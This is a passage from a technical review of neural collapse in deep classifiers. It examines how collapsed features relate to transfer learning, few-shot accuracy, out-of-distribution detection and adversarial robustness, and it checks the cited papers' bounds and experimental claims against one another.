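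For the step to new classes, they treat each class as a single data point. They assume that the source classes and the new classes are random draws from one distribution over classes, just as training and test images are usually draws from one distribution over images. With $l$ source classes, the expected CDNV of a new pair is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\operatorname{Ave}_{i\ne j}V(i,j)\;+\;R\;+\;\Big(1+\frac{4M}{\Delta}\Big)\frac{2\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt l}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

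The average runs over the source classes, and $R$ is a complexity term that also shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt l$. $M$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of any class, and $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between two class means. All three are taken over every class in the distribution, including the new ones, and every feature map that training could have produced.

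The bound's main point is that it tightens as the number of source classes grows, but it is a weak guarantee. The definitions of $\sigma^2$ and $\Delta$ already imply that no pair of classes has a CDNV above $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. Two class means can be at most $2M$ apart, so $1+4M/\Delta$ is at least 3. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound's last term alone then exceeds $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ with fewer than 108 source classes, and the experiments used at most 64. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning via Neural Collapse*, later wrote that the earlier analysis "relies on several unrealistic assumptions", and relaxed them in a new version.

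For a practitioner, the assumption to worry about is probably that the training classes and the new classes come from a common distribution. A network trained on randomly chosen animal species might come close to satisfying it when the new classes are other species, but a network trained on photographs of household objects does not satisfy it when the new task is reading chest X-rays.

If the new classes do have a low CDNV, a few examples of each are enough to classify them. Galanti and colleagues consider a classifier that estimates each of $k$ class means from $n$ examples and picks the nearest. Its expected error is at most $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$, where $V$ is the CDNV. This is a few-shot counterpart of the basic variance inequality. Going from one example per class to an unlimited number only halves the bound, so the tightness of the clusters matters much more than the number of examples.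 However, the bound is loose. With five classes, five examples of each and a CDNV of 0.01, it is 77 per cent, or 13 per cent if each class spreads equally in all directions of a 256-dimensional feature space.

In the experiments, wide residual networks were trained on some of the classes of a dataset, their features were frozen, and a linear classifier was fitted to five classes the network had not seen. Guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. The best set-up reached 61.3 per cent on Mini-ImageNet with one example per class and 74.7 per cent with five. On CIFAR-FS, a random split of the CIFAR100 classes, it reached 72.4 and 82.9 per cent. Specialised few-shot methods were only slightly ahead with one example (up to 62.6 and 72.6 per cent on the two datasets) and further ahead with five (up to 78.6 and 84.7 per cent). The best five-example results, 82.1 and 86.9 per cent, came from another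 method that fits a simple classifier to the features of a pretrained network.

A third dataset, FC-100, also uses the CIFAR100 images but keeps each group of related classes together when dividing them into old and new, so the new classes are less like the old ones. Accuracy with five examples was only 56.9 per cent. That fits the theory, but the tasks are also harder because the 20 new classes come from four groups, so any five of them include at least two from the same group.

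Galanti and colleagues also varied the number of source classes. With more source classes, few-shot accuracy rose and the CDNV on new classes fell, as the theory predicts, but the CDNV on the source classes rose because a task with more classes is harder to fit. Lower learning rates reduced the CDNV on the source classes but raised it on new classes and generally hurt few-shot accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting to the source classes. In both comparisons, the networks that had collapsed most on the source classes had the loosest clusters on new ones.

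Changes during training support the same conclusion. When the learning rate was cut in stages, few-shot accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut and then fell slightly, while the CDNV on new classes rose slowly. Choosing an earlier network by its accuracy on held-out images of the source classes raised five-shot accuracy by about 1.5 to 3 points on the three datasets. So collapse on new classes is associated with good transfer, but stronger collapse on the source classes doesn't indicate better transfer.

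### Labels that erase distinctions

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* gives a simple case in which collapse must do harm. A network is trained to distinguish two superclasses of CIFAR10, animals and objects, each made from five of the ten original classes. If its features collapse completely on test images, every image maps to one of two points. Any classifier that uses these frozen features to recover the original ten classes can give only one answer for each point, so it can name at most two classes. If the classes are equally frequent, its accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent. In general, $K$ superclasses made from $C$ equally frequent classes give a cap of $K/C$.

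The cap holds only if the features are frozen and test collapse is complete, and in real networks test collapse is far from complete. Hui and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that, unlike the thought experiment, meets neither condition. They trained a ResNet18 on eight CIFAR10 classes using only the labels "animal" and "object", saved it at several points during training, and fine-tuned each saved network (retrained all its layers) to tell the eight classes apart. They did the same on MNIST with a fully connected network, which learned to tell odd digits from even ones before it learned all ten digits.

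On both datasets, the saved networks with stronger train collapse had lower test accuracy after fine-tuning. The paper plots this decline but gives no accuracy figures in the text. The MNIST evidence is weak because those tests used 100 images, which gives a standard error of three percentage points at 90 per cent accuracy. The CIFAR10 tests used 2,000 images. On both datasets, the more collapsed networks had also trained for longer, and long training on the wrong labels might make a network harder to retrain for reasons other than the geometry of its last layer.

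Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, avoided that problem by varying the loss. They trained ResNet50 networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with nine losses or regularisers, eight networks for each. They measured clustering by class separation,

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the features of images in the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. Full collapse would give $R^2=1$. They then froze the features and fitted a linear classifier to each of eight other datasets.

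The table shows six of the nine losses. Cosine softmax is cross-entropy on features and class weights scaled to length 1. The Food, Cars and Pets columns give accuracy (%) with frozen features, and the last column gives the average over all eight datasets after fine-tuning the whole network.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ | Food | Cars | Pets | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
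| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Extra last-layer weight decay | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Every alternative to cross-entropy separated the ImageNet classes more and had lower mean transfer accuracy. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and mean transfer accuracy was −0.93.

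Losses differ in many ways, so a comparison within a single loss is more informative. Cosine softmax has a temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 per cent, but the clusters tightened ($R^2$ rose from 0.56 to 0.77) and accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 per cent. With the loss formula, architecture and ImageNet accuracy unchanged, only the tighter clustering accompanied the worse transfer. None of these networks was close to full collapse, though, so the result concerns partial clustering.

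The harm nearly disappears with fine-tuning. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses changed only the last few layers, which fine-tuning alters a great deal anyway. Hui and colleagues, however, saw a decline even after fine-tuning. Their networks had learned two labels rather than 1,000, which may have left less in the earlier layers for fine-tuning to recover. Their saved networks also differed in training time, which is another possible reason.

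Features with more class separation did better when Kornblith and colleagues used them to relearn the ImageNet classifier itself from 40,000 held-out images. In the main comparison, slightly more separation was an advantage on only one dataset, Pets, and 25 of its 37 cat and dog breeds are ImageNet classes.

### Fine structure inside a collapsed cluster

The 20 per cent cap applies only if collapse is complete. Real clusters keep some width, and Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, examined the variation that remains within them. They merged the ten CIFAR10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet18 on the five labels until it showed collapse on NC1 and NC2.

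Each of the five clusters contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers projected the features of each cluster onto two dimensions, split them in two with k-means, and used the halves as new labels. A linear classifier trained on the original features with these ten reconstructed labels reached over 93 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR10 test set, about as good as a network trained on the true labels. Under complete collapse, accuracy could not exceed 50 per cent. Apart from the number of classes, the procedure used the true labels only to match the two halves of each cluster to their original classes. The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

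A network can pass the tests for collapse and still keep information about subclasses. Suppose two superclass means lie 10 apart, and each superclass consists of two subclasses whose centres are 0.1 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the line between them. The CDNV of the superclasses is then about 0.00003, which is small enough to count as collapse. But the boundary between the subclasses is five standard deviations from either centre, so a linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly. Whether the cluster still holds useful distinctions depends on how large the subclass differences are relative to the noise around them, which NC1 does not measure.

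However, this information can disappear. Yang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR100 with its 20 official superclasses, which group similar classes. Bicycles and motorcycles merged, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. When they grouped the classes at random, the subclasses were much easier to separate. The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG networks, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. They proved a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer and four well-separated clusters of inputs that share two labels. The theorem covers a fixed, limited number of training steps, so it does not show that the structure persists through the terminal phase.

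### When collapse costs something

These findings are consistent if the effect of collapse depends on which distinctions the new task needs. Tight clusters do no harm and can help when the task reuses the old classes, as in the relearned ImageNet classifier. A task that divides an old class has to rely on the variation left inside that class's cluster. Airplanes and dogs look so different that a ResNet keeps them apart even when they share a label, but it may not keep crabs and lobsters apart. The Cars dataset requires distinguishing makes and models, which ImageNet's labels mostly ignore, and class separation hurt performance on it more than on Food or Pets.

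For entirely new classes, the number of source classes matters, plausibly because it sets how many directions the features use. In a fully collapsed network with two classes, the difference between their means is the only direction, so a new class can only be placed somewhere along it. With 64 source classes there are 63 directions, and a fox's features can lie partly towards the dogs and partly towards the cats. Having many classes doesn't fully prevent losses in transfer, since Kornblith and colleagues measured such losses with 1,000. But the number of classes does explain why a network with two labels is a poor model of ordinary pretraining, and why Galanti and colleagues, whose new classes were about as specific as the old ones, could get good results from features that cluster.

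### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier will also receive inputs that belong to none of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging these inputs instead of assigning them to a known class. Tight clusters ought to make this easier, because they leave empty space between the classes where an unfamiliar image would stand out.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, report that collapse helps out-of-distribution detection but hurts transfer to the same unfamiliar data. They trained a VGG17 on 100 ImageNet classes and compared its layers. Layers that were more collapsed were better at detection (correlation 0.77) and worse at transfer (−0.60). Later layers are more collapsed, but they have also discarded more of the image in other ways, so comparing layers cannot isolate the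 effect of collapse.

They then built networks meant to have both advantages. The lower part, the encoder, is trained with an extra loss that pushes neighbouring feature vectors apart. The upper part, the projector, consists of two frozen layers meant to encourage collapse. The table compares both parts with an ordinary network. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the features. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. Both errors are percentages averaged over eight datasets. Lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

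| Network | Features | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | projector | 0.393 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.175 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17 | ordinary network | 0.766 | 49.5 | 94.9 |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.341 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.762 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet18 | ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4 | 97.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.748 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
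| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.769 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny | ordinary network | 2.467 | 52.7 | 90.2 |

Within each of the new networks, the projector detects better and the encoder transfers better, as the trade-off theory predicts. The comparison with ordinary networks fits the theory less well. A detector that accepted 95 per cent of images at random would have a detection error of 95, so the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 did no better than chance and are weak baselines. Their features were more collapsed than those of the new encoders, yet they detected worse. The ViT-Tiny projector improved on the ordinary ViT-Tiny by seven points, although its features were slightly less collapsed.

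The link between NC1 and detection error looks weaker still across variants of the VGG17 projector. The standard design had an NC1 of 0.393, where lower values mean stronger collapse, and a detection error of 65.1 per cent. A wider projector (0.320) and a single-layer one (0.375) both collapsed more but had higher errors, at 69.7 and 87.4 per cent. Leaving out the step that scales features to length 1 gave the weakest collapse (0.579), but its error of 68.9 per cent was lower than the 74.0 per cent of a trainable projector with an NC1 of 0.498. Harun and colleagues cite some of these pairs as evidence that collapse improves detection, but across all five variants, stronger collapse does not go with lower error.

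The frozen layers may also work for a different reason than the paper proposes. Their simplex has one vector for each output of the layer, not one for each class. In the standard form that Harun and colleagues give, multiplying by the simplex matrix subtracts the average of a feature vector's entries from every entry and rescales the result slightly. That operation uses no information about the classes, so it is unclear why it should arrange the class means in a simplex.

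Newer detectors use whatever clustering a network already has, without changing the network. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) measures an image's distance from every class mean in units of the within-class spread. A familiar image is close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances vary a lot, while an unfamiliar image's distances tend to be more alike. The score combines the smallest distance with the variance of the distances.

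An exact simplex shows why the variance of an image's distances to the class means carries information. If every pair of means is $K$ apart, an image on its own class mean is at distance zero from that mean and $K$ from the other $C-1$, so the variance is $K^2(C-1)/C^2$, or $0.09K^2$ for ten classes. An image at the global mean is equally far from every class mean, so its variance is zero. The theory also assumes that every familiar test image lies less than $K/2$ from its class mean, which would make the nearest-class-mean rule perfect on familiar data. Kim and Yoon report that the method gave the best results of all those they compared on CIFAR100 and ImageNet. One of their three ImageNet networks has 768 feature dimensions, too few for a simplex of 1,000 classes, so the method does not need the exact geometry.

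*CORE* (2026) uses a related signal. It scores an image partly by how closely a residual, an orthogonal component of the image's feature vector, aligns with the average residual of the predicted class. The average cosine between the two was higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones in all five settings, by 0.267 and 0.325 in two transformers and by 0.048 to 0.086 in convolutional networks. These are differences between averages, so the two groups can still overlap heavily. The differences show that the residuals depend on class, which any features that cluster by class might produce, with or without a simplex.

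All these methods rely on unfamiliar images landing off the class means, which collapse on familiar images does not guarantee. If a network maps a zebra exactly onto its horse cluster, no detector that uses only last-layer features can catch the error, however tight the cluster is. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) similarly argues that the compression that comes with collapse makes detectors miss simple geometric structures.

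Deliberately tightening the clusters can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports this effect for CenterLoss, an added penalty on the distance between features and their class centres. The paper instead recommends a detector that scales features to length 1, which itself encourages early collapse. This detector also combines features from several depths of the network, so it can still use differences between images that the last layer has compressed.

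## Why might a simplex protect against adversarial perturbations?

An attacker fools a classifier by pushing an image's features across a decision boundary, so a network should be harder to fool if its boundaries lie far from its features. In a fully collapsed network, the features of every training image equal their class mean, and the network picks the class with the nearest mean. The closest boundary is therefore halfway to the nearest other mean. For means of a given length, a simplex puts that boundary as far away as possible.

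Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) proved a version of this in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, two years before neural collapse was named. They assume that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. They define robustness as the expected distance from a feature vector to the boundary between two classes, for the pair of classes where this distance is smallest. If the class means are far apart compared with the spread, robustness is almost exactly half the smallest distance between two means. They prove that, among class means of limited length that sum to zero, only a simplex maximises that smallest distance. The noise argument of Papyan and colleagues later relied on the same fact.

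If ten class means have length 1 and form a simplex, they are 1.49 apart and each is 0.745 from the nearest decision boundary. That distance to the boundary would be 0.707 if the means were at right angles and 0.309 if they were equally spaced around a circle. Like the noise argument, this is a good reason to keep every pair of classes well apart, but only a weak reason to require an exact simplex.

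The figure of 0.745 applies to an image whose features are exactly at the class mean. If a new image's features are at a distance $s$ from the mean, the boundary may be as close as $0.745-s$. Test features are much more spread out than training features.

Pang and colleagues accept that raw images are unlikely to follow the distribution in their theorem, so they train a network to turn images into features that do. The theorem therefore measures the attacker's change in feature space, while a real attacker changes pixels.

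### From features to pixels

The link between the two is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

holds for all inputs. It is the same stretching factor that appears in Gao and colleagues' theorem about new images. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves the features by at most $L\varepsilon$. If the boundary is a distance $m$ from the features, no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ can change the prediction.

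Suppose the layers below the classifier can stretch distances by a factor of up to $L = 100$. For the ten-class simplex, the guaranteed radius is then $0.745/100$, or about 0.0075, on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing one colour value of one pixel by two of its 255 steps exceeds that radius. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard CIFAR10 test that allows perturbations with an L2 norm (ordinary straight-line length) of up to 128/255, about 0.50. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, that is a change of just over two steps in each. To guarantee the prediction at this radius, $L$ would have to be below about 1.5.

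Enlarging the simplex does not help, because $L$ grows by the same factor. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing the class scores by a constant divides their Lipschitz constant by the same number, so rescaling the scores does not help either.

For scores with Lipschitz constant $L_F$, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L_F$. The $\sqrt2$ accounts for an attacker lowering the winning score and raising its rival at the same time. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) use a single CIFAR10 image to show that a large margin alone does not make a network robust. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but a perturbation of length 0.07 was enough to remove it. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, but its guaranteed radius was about 0.24, at least three times the length of the perturbation that defeated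 the ResNet.

The simplex cannot keep $L$ small, because it describes only the last layer. With ten classes and weight vectors of length 1, a simplex classifier stretches feature distances by a factor of at most 1.05. Papyan and colleagues had this limit in mind when they predicted that collapse would improve robustness. The rest of the stretching happens in the layers below, which NC1 to NC4 do not constrain.

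Parseval networks are a different case, although Kothapalli mentions them in support of the idea that tight frames improve robustness. Cisse and others constrained the weights of their hidden layers to be close to tight frames, which limits the stretching at each layer. The improved robustness they reported on CIFAR10 and SVHN is evidence for limiting $L$ throughout the network, but it is little evidence about the value of a simplex at the end.

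Collapse can even force $L$ to be large. If two training images from different classes are a distance $r$ apart, a collapsed network must map them to points 1.49 apart, so $L$ is at least $1.49/r$. An $L$ below 1.5 is therefore possible only if no such pair is closer than about 1. A similar limit applies to any robust classifier, however, because no classifier can be robust at a radius of 0.5 around both of two images that have different labels and are less than 1 apart.

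### What a small guarantee leaves open

The radius $m/L$ is a lower bound, so a network with a small value may still be robust. For example, suppose two training inputs lie on a line at 0 and 10, with features $-1$ and $+1$ and a decision boundary where the feature is zero. The table compares three ways the feature could change between them.

| Where the feature rises from −1 to +1 | $L$ | Guaranteed radius | True distance from the input at 10 to the boundary |
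|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily from 0 to 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Only between 4.95 and 5.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Only between 9.9 and 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three maps collapse perfectly on the training inputs. The second and third have the same guarantee, but the second is as robust as the first, while a tiny change to the input at 10 changes the third map's prediction. Collapse fixes the features at the training inputs, but robustness depends on where the features change between those inputs.

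Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard and impractical for large networks, so researchers usually bound it by multiplying the constants of the individual layers. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by at most 26 per cent give a bound of about 100. The true constant may be much lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite constant over all possible inputs, so this global argument provides no guarantee for them.

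Estimates of the Lipschitz constant that cover only inputs near a given image are less pessimistic. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), such local estimates gave a mean guaranteed radius 6.14 times the one obtained from a crude global bound of 236.4, the same gain as lowering that bound to about 38. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses local behaviour to explain why networks often withstand perturbations in tests that are much larger than the theoretical radius.

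*Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) explains that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius, while a guarantee gives a lower bound. If the guarantee is 0.0075 and no attack succeeds below 0.5, the true radius could be anywhere between the two.

### Does training find robust solutions?

Gradient descent tends towards large margins, so it might still favour networks whose features change halfway between the classes. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can fail to do so even when a robust network exists.

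They study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the logistic or exponential loss, once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of a margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This margin is relative to the size of the weights and is not the distance from an input to the boundary.

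The inputs have $d$ dimensions and come from $k$ normally distributed clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. The clusters are far enough apart for a robust network to exist. This network has one hidden unit per cluster, and each unit stays inactive on inputs from the other clusters. Changing the network's prediction requires a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$.

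Training does not find this network when there are many clusters. Frei and colleagues prove that, at convergence, the trained networks classify new examples almost perfectly. They also prove that if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips nearly every prediction. The same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on nearly all inputs and on all such networks, whatever their width. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would be far more robust on the same data.

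*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) uses a similar model in which the mechanism is easier to see. Each of two classes consists of several subclasses, and the $K$ subclass centres have length 1 and are exactly at right angles to each other. Min and Vidal conjecture that an ordinary ReLU network, started from very small weights, learns only one direction per class, the average of that class's subclass centres. Such a network sums an input's components along the positive class's centres, does the same for the negative class, sets any negative sum to zero, and subtracts the second result from the first.

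Suppose there are 100 subclasses, 50 in each class. An input at a positive centre has a score of 1. Shifting it by 0.01 along each of the 100 centre directions, away from the positive centres and towards the negative ones, lowers the score by 0.01 per direction. The score therefore falls to zero, although the whole shift has length only 0.1. With $K$ subclasses, this classifier fails at a radius of about $1/\sqrt K$, although the halfway point to the nearest centre of the other class is 0.707 away.

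Min and Vidal change the activation function to raise each hidden unit's response to a power $p$, with a correction for the size of the unit's weights. They conjecture that for $p\ge3$, up to some limit, the network learns a separate direction for every subclass. With $p=3$, the shift of length 0.1 lowers the score only from 1 to 0.97, because cubing makes the small responses negligible. They prove that this classifier withstands nearly any perturbation of length up to 0.707 if there is little noise within the subclasses.

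The theorem covers the two classifiers, but it is still a conjecture that training finds them. Min and Vidal support the conjecture with a partial analysis of early training and with simulations. They trained networks on data with ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, and the trained networks came close to the predicted classifiers for both $p=1$ and $p=3$.

In this example, the fragile network is the collapsed one. In the ordinary ReLU network, all centres of the same class produce the same hidden features, so the within-class variance at the centres is zero. In the robust network, each subclass activates its own hidden units. With 50 subclasses per class, the CDNV at the centres is 24.5, which is far from collapse.

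But collapse does not cause the first network's fragility. Suppose we give the robust network an extra layer whose only input feature is the network's original score. This feature is $+1$ at every positive centre and $-1$ at every negative one, so the enlarged network has collapsed perfectly at the centres, yet it makes the same robust predictions as before.

Min and Vidal found a related pattern on MNIST when they trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. Networks with a higher $p$ spread their hidden features over more dimensions and resisted attacks better. Min and Vidal conjecture that the weaker collapse explains the greater robustness, but the new activation function could have caused both.

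These results concern two-layer networks and two classes, a much simpler setting than deep image classification, and the effect is strong only when there are many subclasses. With ten subclasses, the fragile classifier's critical radius is 0.32, a little under half that of the robust one. Frei and colleagues also make strict assumptions. For inputs with as many dimensions as a CIFAR10 image, these allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly orthogonal and the noise has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$ in each direction. The theorems show that gradient training can produce networks that are accurate and have large margins but are not robust, though they do not establish that this is why deep image classifiers are fragile.

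### Controlling the stretch or the geometry

Designers who want a guarantee of robustness usually limit the Lipschitz constant directly. Many of the networks that Brau and colleagues review use layers that cannot increase distances, and are trained to produce large score margins. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a margin above 0.71 guarantees that no perturbation within the standard CIFAR10 radius of 0.50 changes the prediction. A simplex could be useful in such a network, because moving an image's features a given distance would require changing its pixels by at least that distance. But the guarantee applies to each image separately and does not require collapse. It also covers wrong predictions, so an image whose features land on the wrong class mean can be robustly misclassified.

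*CÆNL* (2026), which proposes a training method based on collapse, treats robustness as something to test separately rather than infer from tight clusters on clean images. Other recent work tries to gain robustness by choosing the feature geometry. *3D-ANC* (2025) builds on the simplex to recognise objects from sets of 3D points. *CCAR* (2026) rejects the simplex for a block-diagonal geometry, which keeps the classes in separate groups of feature dimensions, and argues that the nearly empty regions between them absorb perturbations. The two geometries may differ less than this suggests, because class means in separate dimensions are at right angles, and means of equal length at right angles form a simplex once centred.

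## What happens to the simplex under attack and in adversarial training?

A network can reach neural collapse on its training images and still misclassify all of them after changes too small to see. Su and colleagues studied how such changes affect the features. They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) for 400 epochs, far into the terminal phase, with three runs of each. During training they measured NC1 to NC4 on the clean training images, the same images with random noise, and the same images under attack.

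The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). In the main experiments it could change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. This is a limit on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Starting from the original image, the attack repeats the update

$$x \;\leftarrow\; \Pi\big(x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal L(x,y))\big)$$

ten times. Each update moves every colour value by $\alpha$, here two steps, in the direction that raises the loss on the correct class $y$. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. Su and colleagues always attacked the network as it stood at the current epoch.

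The random noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 8/255 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR10 image, this noise typically has a Euclidean length of 1.74, which is also the maximum length of the attack's perturbation.

Random noise hardly changed the collapse measurements. Adversarial attacks can reduce accuracy to 0 per cent, and Su and colleagues found neither tight clusters nor a simplex in the attacked features. Papyan and colleagues had listed stability against both random and adversarial noise among the benefits of collapse, but at this scale the results support only stability against random noise.

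An attack can do far more damage than random noise of the same length because its effects add up instead of mostly cancelling. Suppose that, near some image, the lead of the correct class depends equally strongly on all 3,072 colour values. An attacker can push every value in the harmful direction, for a total effect 3,072 times that of one value. Random pushes of the same size typically have a total effect only $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times that of one value. The attack is then about 55 times as effective as the noise. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise even when a decision boundary is very close in the worst direction.

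### Where attacked features land

Whether the simplex disappears under attack depends partly on how one groups the images. Su and colleagues first grouped the attacked images by their true class. If the attack sends some cats to the dog cluster and others to the frog cluster, the "cat" features will be widely spread even if each lands exactly on a class mean.

For example, suppose an attack spreads the features of each class evenly over the nine wrong corners of a ten-class simplex. The mean for the attacked cat images is then the average of those nine corners, which is the original cat mean reversed and shrunk to a ninth of its length. The variance within classes is 80 times the variance between them, although every feature vector sits on a corner. At the other extreme, if the attack moved every cat to the dog corner, every dog to the frog corner, and so on around the ten classes, NC1 and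 NC2 would indicate perfect collapse at zero accuracy.

Su and colleagues therefore regrouped the attacked images by the class the network predicted. Each group's mean pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's clean mean, although the lengths of the group means varied. The attack moves an image's features from near one class mean to near another, which they call cluster leaping.

They point out that this was not a foregone conclusion, because the attack only raises the loss on the true class and has no particular destination. The gradient of the cross-entropy suggests why it ends up near a class mean. With respect to the features, the gradient is

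$$\sum_j p_j w_j - w_y ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. Once a single wrong class $j$ has most of the probability, this is close to $w_j-w_y$. By self-duality, that vector points from the mean of the true class towards the mean of class $j$. Features that start at $\mu_y$ and follow the gradient therefore head for $\mu_j$. The loss goes on rising beyond $\mu_j$, which may be why the lengths vary. This is only a partial explanation, since the attacker controls the pixels and cannot move the features in any direction at will.

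The simplex is defined for classes of equal size, but grouping images by prediction can make the groups unequal, because an untargeted attack may move many images into one class and hardly any into another. Su and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks, which lower the loss on a chosen wrong class instead of raising it on the true one. They perturbed the images of each class towards the next class in the list. Every attack succeeded, so the groups stayed the same size.

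On CIFAR10, the means of the targeted groups had nearly the equal angles of a simplex and were aligned with the classifier's weights. But their lengths remained unequal, and the features within each group stayed spread out. Every image of a class now had the same target class, so this spread cannot come from images being sent to different targets. The paper's introduction overstates the result when it says that attacked points land "almost exactly in the target class-mean vertex". The small angles were measured on group averages, which would be the same whether the features were tightly clustered or widely spread around the target class mean.

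Even so, the targeted attacks show that the spacing of the simplex provides little protection. An attacker only needs to move the features halfway to another class mean to change the prediction, and these attacks moved them roughly the whole way, to a class chosen in advance and not just the most similar one.

Collapse on clean training data is therefore not sufficient for adversarial robustness. The attacks succeeded on the same images on which the network had collapsed, so poor generalisation does not explain the failure. The result does not refute the 2020 study's more modest observation that robustness increased during the terminal phase, because that study measured the smallest successful perturbation. If training doubled that perturbation from half a step to one step per colour value, accuracy at a radius of 8 steps would be zero both before and after. Su and colleagues also tested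 smaller radii of 2 and 4 steps on their standard networks, and found that the collapse measurements worsened steadily as the attack grew stronger.

### Two matching simplices in adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version. It looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\operatorname{Ave}_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

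In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, and each training step then uses only the perturbed images. Su and colleagues used the same ten-step attack to generate these images and trained until the networks classified all the training images correctly, both clean and attacked.

These networks also collapsed. The clean training images formed one simplex and the attacked images another, and the two coincided by the end of training. The angle between clean and attacked class means first grew, then shrank towards zero. Su and colleagues explain that early in training, a network has no clear clusters for an attack to disrupt. As clusters form, attacks displace more of the features, until the network learns to resist them.

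The second simplex is less surprising under the unconstrained features model, which treats an attacked image as one more free feature vector with the same label as the original. A network that can fit the attacked images should therefore collapse them too. But as Su and colleagues note, the model cannot be used to reason about perturbations of the data, so it cannot predict whether a real network will fit the attacked images.

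The features of attacked images were more spread out than those of clean images, even though training used only attacked images. This is likely because the attack picks a high-loss point near each image. Other points within the attack radius, including the clean image at its centre, will usually have a lower loss and features closer to the class mean.

As the radius used in training increased from 2 to 8 steps, networks showed stronger collapse on images attacked with 8 steps. This is weak evidence that the simplex makes a network robust. Both standard and adversarially trained networks form a simplex on clean images, so the clean simplex cannot explain the difference in their robustness. Only adversarially trained networks also form one on attacked images, and a network can hardly do that without first classifying those images correctly.

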